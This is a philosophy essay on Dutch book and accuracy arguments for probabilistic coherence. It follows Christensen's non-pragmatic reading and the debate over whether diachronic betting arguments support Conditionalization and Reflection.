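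Vineberg also doubts that incoherence has to be a fault in simple agents. As in the rain example, reversing the trades turns the sure loss into a sure gain. The agent with credences of 1/3 then buys both tickets for 67 cents and collects a dollar. Hájek calls a set of bets that guarantees a gain a "Czech book". A simple agent, who wants only money, would get rich by being incoherent if "Czech bookies" offered him only bets of this kind.

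Hájek responds, as Vineberg reports, by considering bets that an agent finds favourable as well as those she finds exactly fair. Someone with coherent credences of 1/2 in P and 1/2 in not-P would buy both tickets at 33 cents each, so she can make the same certain profit. Being coherent loses her no profit here, and it still protects her from the sure loss.

Christensen can give a simpler answer. Someone who prices the two tickets at 67 cents, when together they are certain to pay a dollar, has made a mistake about prices whether he buys or sells. The Czech bookies reward this mistake, just as the Thought Police might have rewarded incoherence, but the reward doesn't make it good reasoning in either case.

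Vineberg's main objection is harder to answer, because it threatens the step from simple agents to real people. A referee asked Christensen why we shouldn't conclude only that incoherence is irrational for simple agents. He replies that this would be the right conclusion if the basic fault lay in the agent's preferences, since people with other preferences might not share it. But he thinks the preferences only help diagnose the fault. He sees no reason to think the agent's simple values create it, and he thinks it could exist even in somebody who never evaluates anything.

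This doesn't quite meet the objection. Tests on heavy drinkers can't show that a drug harms everyone, because the harm might come from the drug and the alcohol together, just as a simple agent's sure loss might come from its credences and values together. The converse theorem helps, because it shows that simple agents with coherent credences are never open to a sure loss, so their values alone can't be the cause. It helps more that the particular values don't matter. We can replace the dollars with units of anything else the agent wants, and the same incoherent credences will justify the same kind of bad bet. Vineberg accepts this and concludes that the Dutch book shows that incoherence is a defect in how people evaluate things, given that their credences guide their evaluations.

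That leaves the person whose credences don't guide her evaluations at all, such as the one who has no desires and thinks rain is more likely than rain or snow. I agree with Christensen that she is making a mistake. But this is a direct judgment about her beliefs, and what happens to simple agents wouldn't give anyone who didn't already share it a reason to accept it.

### Certainty about logic

The logic in these examples is easy, but coherence also requires certainty in tautologies that nobody would recognize. Suppose a student works through a long formula and correctly concludes that it is a tautology. A logician who is almost never wrong about such formulas then tells her that it isn't. She would be arrogant to remain certain. Yet if her credence falls to 0.6, she is incoherent and open to a sure loss.

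Talbott gives the example of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. After Wiles first presented it, a colleague found an error, and Wiles produced a new proof a year later. It would have been irrational for Wiles to be certain straight away that the new proof had no errors, so he should have been less confident of the theorem than of the premises from which he had derived it. Those degrees of confidence are incoherent if the theorem does follow from the premises.

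The Dutch book also reveals less in these cases. The agent who was more confident of rain than of rain or snow could have calculated her loss from what she already knew, but the student would first have to settle whether the formula is a tautology, which is what she and the logician disagree about.

According to Talbott, Christensen defends coherence as an ideal by starting with a person we would call irrational for missing a consequence of her own beliefs. He then treats every such failure as a departure from the same ideal, including those nobody could help. He contrasts these failures with ignorance of facts. An ideally rational person might not know a fact because she lacked evidence, but no one needs evidence from the world to be justified in believing a logical truth. He also denies that a theory of rationality has to give useful advice, since its aim can simply be to explain what rationality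 is.

Talbott answers that failing to look for evidence can be irrational too, as Christensen admits. If we generalized from those failures in the same way, an ideally rational person would have to know every fact. Talbott mentions a more modest standard, which requires credences to respect only the short and simple consequences of the probability laws. By that standard, the agent in the rain example would still be irrational and the student would not, though it is hard to see where to set the limit on "short and simple".

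Vineberg suggests that coherence may be one of several ideals that can conflict, and I think this handles the student's case better. The student falls short of coherence because she is respecting another ideal, which is to take seriously the evidence that she has made a mistake. Christensen can then keep coherence as an ideal, but he can't infer that she would be more reasonable, all things considered, if she ignored the logician.

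### Two other arguments for coherence

Maher wanted probabilists to abandon the Dutch book argument and rely on representation theorems, which start from the rules a person's preferences obey and represent the person as having coherent credences. He took these to be the person's actual credences because he regarded credences as essentially a device for interpreting preferences.

Christensen rejects Maher's step for the same reasons he refuses to define credences by bets. He also cites Lyle Zynda, who argued that incoherent credences can fit the same preferences equally well if we combine them with the person's values in a non-standard way. Christensen replaces Maher's step with his principle about preferring prizes that depend on the more probable proposition.

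This argument applies to everyone and doesn't use the package principle, although it relies on rules for preferences that some philosophers find implausible. It also doesn't assume negation coherence but, as Christensen states it, the argument doesn't seem to establish negation coherence either. His principle concerns only which of two propositions the agent is more confident of. An agent with credences of 1/3 in P, 1/3 in not-P and 1 in "P or not-P" would rank prizes exactly as an agent with credences of 1/2, 1/2 and 1 would. To fault the first agent, Christensen needs a further assumption about what the numbers mean. Vineberg's objection also remains, because the argument still uses preferences to judge beliefs.

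James Joyce's 1998 accuracy argument uses no preferences among bets or prizes. It starts, as Pettigrew explains, from the idea that credences can represent the world more or less well. For any incoherent credences, there are alternatives that are certain to be more accurate. Suppose we count truth as 1 and falsehood as 0, and measure inaccuracy by adding the squared distances between each credence and the truth. The agent with credences of 1/3 in P and in not-P scores 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9 whether P is true or false. Credences of 1/2 in each would score 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, which is less inaccurate in either case.

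The argument therefore avoids the package principle and Vineberg's objection, and it explains what is wrong with violating negation coherence without assuming that such violations are wrong. But it depends heavily on how we measure inaccuracy. If we add the distances without squaring them, both pairs of credences score 1 and the agent has no reason to change. Defenders need to show that squaring, or something like it, is the right way to measure inaccuracy.

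Neither the representation theorem argument nor the accuracy argument makes an exception for the student who trusts the logician. The credences in a representation theorem are 1 for every tautology, and a credence of 0.6 in a tautology is further from the truth than a credence of 1 however the world turns out.

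## Does the argument extend to how beliefs should change?

The probability axioms govern the credences a person has at one time. Bayesians also want rules for changing credences, and in the 1970s and 1980s they extended the betting argument to supply them. Christensen rejected the extension in 1991 and partly relented in 1996.

### Two principles and the bets behind them

Both principles use conditional credences. A person's credence in A given E, written Cr(A | E), is how confident she is of A on the supposition that E is true. If she is coherent, it equals Cr(A and E) divided by Cr(E).

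Conditionalization is the rule that when one learns exactly E, one's new credence in A should equal one's old credence in A given E. In *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, Christensen has a credence of 0.7 that there will be red wine tonight, and 0.9 given that dinner is sausages. If he learns only that dinner is sausages, his credence in red wine should rise to 0.9.

Reflection, which Bas van Fraassen defended in 1984, is the principle that one's credence in A, supposing one's future credence in A will be r, should be r.

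A Dutch strategy is a plan of bets made at different times that guarantees the agent a loss. The bookie offers some bets today, waits, and offers more later, always at odds that match the agent's credences at that moment. David Lewis devised one against anybody whose rule for changing beliefs departs from Conditionalization, and Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, sets it out. Suppose that the agent's credence in A given E is c, but that on learning E she would adopt the lower credence c − d. Today the bookie sells her three tickets at her own prices:

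- $1 if A and E are both true
- $c if E is false
- $d if E is true

Together they cost her c + d × Cr(E). If E is false, she collects c. If E is true, she collects d, and the bookie buys back her ticket on A at her new price of c − d, so she ends up with c. Either way she loses d × Cr(E).

Van Fraassen's strategy against people who violate Reflection has the same structure, except that E is now a proposition about the agent's own future credence. Mahtani (2015) gives the example of Delia in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*. Delia has a credence of 0.7 that kebabs are healthy, and she thinks there is a 20 percent chance that by 10 p.m. she will be drunk and have a credence of 0.9. Her present credence conditional on this happening is still 0.7. The two credences differ by 0.2, and she gives the drunken scenario a probability of 0.2, so with £1 tickets a bookie can take 4p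 from her for certain.

### A drug that makes people sure they can fly

Delia seems sensible, and Christensen had a more extreme case. Suppose a drug makes people sure they can fly, and someone thinks she may take it tomorrow. According to Reflection, on the supposition that she will be sure tomorrow that she can fly, she should be sure now that she will be able to fly then. But she knows the drug would affect her confidence and not her ability to fly, so even on that supposition her credence should stay close to zero.

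William Talbott gave the more ordinary example of people expecting to forget what they had for breakfast. A woman who is certain today that she ate eggs may expect to be unsure of it in a year, but that expectation gives her no reason to be unsure now.

Reflection can also conflict with the probability axioms. Miller (2022), in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, retells Christensen's example of a woman who suspects that a drug will give her a credence of 0.95 in the proposition that she has no credence above 0.9. If it does, she will have a credence above 0.9, so the proposition will be false. To be coherent, her credence in the proposition, conditional on the drug having this effect, must therefore be 0, but Reflection requires it to be 0.95.

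Christensen therefore had to explain why a sure loss would count against incoherent credences and not against Delia.

### The couple and the bookie

He imagines shopping with his wife. His credence in rain today is 25 percent, and hers is 50 percent. A bookie offers him a bet in which he wins $1 if it stays dry and loses $3 if it rains, which is fair by his credence. The bookie then offers her a bet in which she wins $2 if it rains and loses $2 if it stays dry, which is fair by her credence.

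| Weather | His bet | Her bet | The couple's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | −$3 | +$2 | −$1 |
| Dry | +$1 | −$2 | −$1 |

The bookie is certain to make $1. His profit reveals a real inconsistency, since nobody could coherently hold both credences at once. But neither spouse has made a mistake, because two people's opinions about the weather don't have to agree. Christensen concludes that a guaranteed loss can reveal that a set of beliefs is inconsistent but cannot show that the set ought to be consistent. We already think that one person's beliefs at one time ought to be consistent, so in that case the loss reveals a fault.

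A bookie who could foresee changes of mind could profit from one person in the same way. Mahtani describes someone whose credence that the cricket will be cancelled is 1/2 in the morning and 3/4 by lunchtime. A bookie who knew this in advance could buy a £1 ticket on cancellation from her for 50p, then sell her one for 75p at lunch. The payoffs on the two tickets cancel, so she loses 25p. But she may have changed her mind because dark clouds gathered, and it would have been foolish to keep her old credence just to stay consistent.

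Mahtani thinks this bookie has an unfair advantage and should learn the agent's credences only as she comes to have them. That restriction is reasonable, but Delia's bookie satisfies it and still profits by combining bets she finds fair when sober with one she finds fair when drunk. A defender of Reflection therefore still needs a reason why her sober and drunk opinions ought to agree.

The defender might answer that Reflection concerns only what a person thinks today about her future credences, not whether today's credences match tomorrow's, so someone who violates it has a fault in her present beliefs. Christensen considered a parallel requirement for two people. Suppose a husband doesn't know his wife's credence in rain. He thinks it as likely as not that her credence is 50 percent, and supposing that it is, he is still 25 percent confident of rain. The bookie can make both of the earlier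 bets conditional on her credence being 50 percent. He adds an even bet in which the husband wins 50 cents if her credence is 50 percent and loses 50 cents if it isn't. The couple then loses 50 cents whatever her credence is and whether or not it rains.

To rule out such losses, the husband would have to adopt whatever credence he supposed his wife to have. This requirement also concerns only his present beliefs, but it is absurd as a general rule because he may have good reason to think she is a pessimist. The loss comes from combining his beliefs with hers. Delia's credences at the start of the evening are coherent too, so by the converse theorem no set of bets at that time could guarantee her a loss.

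### Commitment to a rule

On Christensen's 1991 view, the betting arguments for Reflection and Conditionalization both fail. The second failure is harder to accept because Conditionalization is much more plausible. Skyrms replied that Christensen and other sceptics had looked only at the credences held on different days. Lewis's argument applies to what Skyrms calls an "epistemic strategy", which is the agent's present credences together with her rule, also held today, for revising them after each possible observation. Brad Armendt similarly took the argument to target the agent's present commitment to a pattern of revision, and said that this commitment places her inconsistency at a single time.

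This reply handles the other cases well. The cricket fan can change her mind by following a rule that agrees with her morning credences, and someone who fears the flying drug is not committed to the beliefs it would give her.

Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher objected that an agent who saw a Dutch strategy coming would refuse the opening bets. Skyrms showed that refusing doesn't help if the bookie comes back after she learns E. She will then sell a ticket on A for c − d, although before learning E she considers it worth c in that situation. So she already expects to lose d × Cr(E), the same amount as if she had bet. But Skyrms agreed with Levi and Maher that the result doesn't show that everyone must have an updating rule, or that people should avoid such losses whatever the consequences.

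Christensen accepted in 1996 that the fault might lie in a present commitment, but he disagreed with Skyrms about what the fault was. Skyrms had treated having an updating rule as equivalent to accepting certain odds today. As a counterexample, Christensen says he might be disposed to become confident that a friend will quit smoking on hearing that the friend is trying, simply because the news would move him. That disposition doesn't incline him now to bet at long odds that a friend who tries will succeed.

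Even a deliberate commitment to adopt a belief may not affect which bets are fair now. Maher imagined a superior being who offers a man eternal bliss for coming to believe that pigs can fly. The man might commit to taking a drug that produces the belief, but he wouldn't bet on flying pigs beforehand. A commitment bears on which bets are fair only if the agent thinks the resulting beliefs would be reasonable.

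### Dinner at Thong Thai

Christensen also asked why, if the fault is there from the start, the bookie has to wait before exploiting it. In his example, he is going to dinner with his department at a restaurant the Chair has chosen. His credence that it is Thong Thai is 0.5, and his credence that he will enjoy dinner, given that it is Thong Thai, is 0.9. If he learned only that they were going there, his credence that he will enjoy dinner would become 0.9 under conditionalization but 0.8 under his own rule.

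In the usual Dutch strategy, the bookie makes two bets with him now and a third after he learns that it is Thong Thai. Christensen moves the third bet to the start and makes it conditional on their going there:

| Outcome | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thong Thai, and he enjoys it | +$10 | +$5 | −$20 | −$5 |
| Thong Thai, and he doesn't | −$90 | +$5 | +$80 | −$5 |
| Somewhere else | $0 | −$5 | $0 | −$5 |

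Bet 1 is fair at his credence of 0.9 and Bet 2 at his credence of 0.5. Bet 3 is fair at 0.8, the credence his rule would give him. Together, the bets lose him $5 whatever happens. They are all in place before he learns anything, so a change of mind can't explain the loss.

His present credences do not sanction Bet 3 as fair. Given those credences, he would expect to lose $10 on it if they went to Thong Thai. Christensen suggests that his endorsement of the rule could sanction the bet. If he thinks 0.8 is the reasonable credence to have on learning only that they are going to Thong Thai, he seems justified now in judging Bet 3 fair. The sure loss then shows that his rule and his credences conflict.

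Christensen had reservations about extending the argument to updating rules. He thought it was clearer that a credence sanctions a bet than that endorsing a rule does, and he wasn't confident he could say exactly what the right kind of endorsement was. An updating rule also isn't a belief, so calling it "inconsistent" with a person's credences stretches the word. Deductive logic has no comparable rule for changing beliefs. Someone who believes "if P then Q" and learns P may come to believe Q, or may instead give up "if P then Q".

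### Endorsing each part of the rule

Christensen therefore tried treating endorsement of a rule as a belief. One might express confidence in a rule by applying Reflection to it instead of to one's actual future credences. Reflection would then require that, supposing the rule, correctly applied to the evidence one will get, yields a credence of n in A, one's credence in A should be n. This would avoid the problem of the flying drug, because the rule need not recommend the credence that the drug causes.

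But a person could have this overall confidence in a rule that contains mistakes. Christensen imagines a poker guide that lists the probability of drawing to a straight from each possible hand. Because of two misprints, it gives 0.05 for two equally common types of hand whose true probabilities are 0.025 and 0.075. Someone who knows this, and supposes only that the guide will give 0.05 for her next hand, should have a credence of 0.05 that she will draw to a straight, because the errors average out. But she would be wrong to endorse either entry.

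So Christensen's principle applies to each component of the rule separately. Let I be a possible input, such as becoming certain just that dinner is at Thong Thai, and let P<sub>R,I</sub>(A) be the credence in A that rule R prescribes for that input. To endorse the rule is to satisfy, for every input:

Cr(A | I and P<sub>R,I</sub>(A) = n) = n

If he endorses his restaurant rule in this sense, his present credence that he will enjoy dinner is 0.8, conditional on his becoming certain just of Thong Thai and his rule then prescribing 0.8. This ordinary conditional credence sanctions a version of Bet 3 that takes effect only if he becomes certain in this way. Together with Bets 1 and 2, this bet again costs him $5.

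This loss depends on two assumptions about learning. If they eat at Thong Thai, he must become certain of that and nothing else beforehand, and he must not become certain of it if they are going somewhere else. Suppose he becomes certain that they will eat at Thong Thai, but they end up at the Faculty Club and he hates his dinner. Bet 1 is off, he loses $5 on Bet 2 and wins $80 on the new bet, so he is $75 ahead. Christensen thought the need for such assumptions limited the argument's force.

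If he is certain that both assumptions hold, he is also certain that he will eat at Thong Thai if and only if he becomes certain of that and nothing else. Credences of 0.9 given one and 0.8 given the other are then incoherent. If he isn't certain of the assumptions, the two credences may differ for good reason. For example, he might suspect that the Chair would announce the restaurant in advance only if she had heard that the cook was ill.

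Christensen concluded that both of his new arguments were better than the Dutch strategies but weaker than the argument for coherence at one time. This is much softer than the 1991 verdict, but the new arguments still don't support the full rule, because the bets count only against endorsing a deviant rule. They don't show any fault in a person who endorses Conditionalization but then, on hearing the news, lowers his credence to 0.8 because he is in a bad mood.

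### Can a better test separate the two principles?

Mahtani also wants to keep the good betting arguments and reject the one for Reflection. She starts from a standard definition of logical inconsistency, on which a set of sentences is inconsistent if no interpretation of its non-logical words makes them all true. She then counts an agent as incoherent only if some bets the agent finds fair would lose the agent money under every interpretation.

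Agents who violate the probability axioms fail this test, because a Dutch book against them depends only on the logical form of the sentences. Delia passes because her bets mention her "credence" at 10 p.m., and we can reinterpret that word so that the sentence "her credence is 0.9" is false when her actual credence is 0.9. The conditional bet is then called off, but the bookie, who goes by her actual credence, still sells her the late ticket on kebabs. If that ticket pays, she finishes 6p ahead.

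The Dutch strategy against deviant updating still works when reinterpreted, because its bets concern only the evidence and the hypothesis. But the bookie has to know beforehand what the agent would believe on getting the evidence, and Mahtani leaves open whether this information should count in judging whether the agent is coherent. Forgetting is one reason for doubt. Somebody who eats meatballs tonight may be unsure in a year whether she did, even if she has learned nothing relevant, and she would count as incoherent under Conditionalization. A modified rule could apply only to people who have lost no evidence.

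Mahtani's test also gives different results for Christensen's two arguments. The restaurant bets in the table pass because they mention only where he eats and whether he enjoys it, so they lose money under any interpretation. The version with the endorsement principle fails the test because it needs a connection between eating at Thong Thai and becoming certain of it, and that connection isn't a matter of logical form.

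Other philosophers dispute whether violating Reflection leads to a sure loss at all. Rescorla (2016), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, argues that van Fraassen's argument relies on dubious assumptions that agents are infallible. Without those assumptions, a coherent agent who violates Reflection but obeys Conditionalization faces no sure loss, while an agent who updates by another rule still does.

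Zollman and Dorst (2025), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, find that the answer depends on why the agent violates Reflection and what the bookie can do. Their version of the principle requires a person's present credence to equal her expected future credence. Suppose a woman will become certain of heads if a fair coin lands heads, but will stay at 0.5 if it lands tails. Her expected future credence in heads is 0.75, but her present credence is 0.5. A bookie can buy a $1 ticket on heads from her for 50 cents today and, if her price is still 50 cents tomorrow, sell her two tickets at that price. She loses 50 cents however the coin lands.

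She could protect herself by noticing tomorrow that her price is still 50 cents, from which she could infer that the coin had landed tails. If she doesn't know her own credences, she may not notice until she acts on them. She is safe from a bookie who has to fix all his bets in advance, but once she can infer her credences from her actions, she has no excuse for not correcting them. Zollman and Dorst conclude that coherent violations of Reflection can last only if the link between a person's credences and her actions is unreliable. Christensen's objection doesn't depend on how this debate turns out, because he grants that the bookie can win and denies that this shows a fault.

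### Is a person over time like a married couple?

Miller agrees with Christensen that a Dutch strategy is like a disagreement between two people, but he thinks a Dutch book is no different. He compares all three to what computer scientists call Byzantine failures, in which a faulty component produces arbitrary values that the system does not detect or correct. Two friends who add up a restaurant bill and get different totals have this problem, and so does one person who adds it up twice and gets different totals. A slip in arithmetic can also make someone's credences incoherent at a single time. Miller concludes that there is no principled reason to count only Dutch books against an agent's rationality.

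But a common cause doesn't show that the results are equally irrational, and disagreement often isn't caused by a malfunction. The wife may have seen a forecast that her husband missed. Miller allows that ideal agents would differ when their evidence differs, so they too could have credences of 25 and 50 percent and lose a dollar to the bookie.

Easwaran and Stern raise a more promising challenge in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*. They think that couples sometimes should agree. If the husband and wife disagree about the weather while shopping for tonight's dinner, he may buy a roast to eat by the fire while she buys strawberries and cheese for a picnic, and they will have wasted money either way. Easwaran and Stern hold that people are under rational pressure to cohere whenever they share a goal and can coordinate. They apply the same condition to one person at different times.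 Her earlier and later selves usually share goals and can coordinate through memory, but a religious conversion or a night of heavy drinking can prevent this. Easwaran and Stern therefore agree with Christensen that Conditionalization is not a universal requirement.

They apply this to accuracy as well as to money. If two people have credences of 0.4 and 0.6 in the same proposition, their squared distances from the truth add up to 0.52 whether it is true or false. If both moved to 0.5, the total would fall to 0.50. Two scientists working on one project might care about that total, while rivals would not.

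Christensen can grant that the couple should coordinate their shopping. They could agree to buy pasta, which would be fine in any weather, without agreeing about the chance of rain. Easwaran and Stern answer that people who plan together can't foresee every choice they will face, so they need shared credences to guide them. But a couple can act on an agreed probability of rain for the afternoon while each privately holds a different one. The wasted roast gives the husband a reason to go along with his wife's forecast, but it isn't evidence that it will rain.
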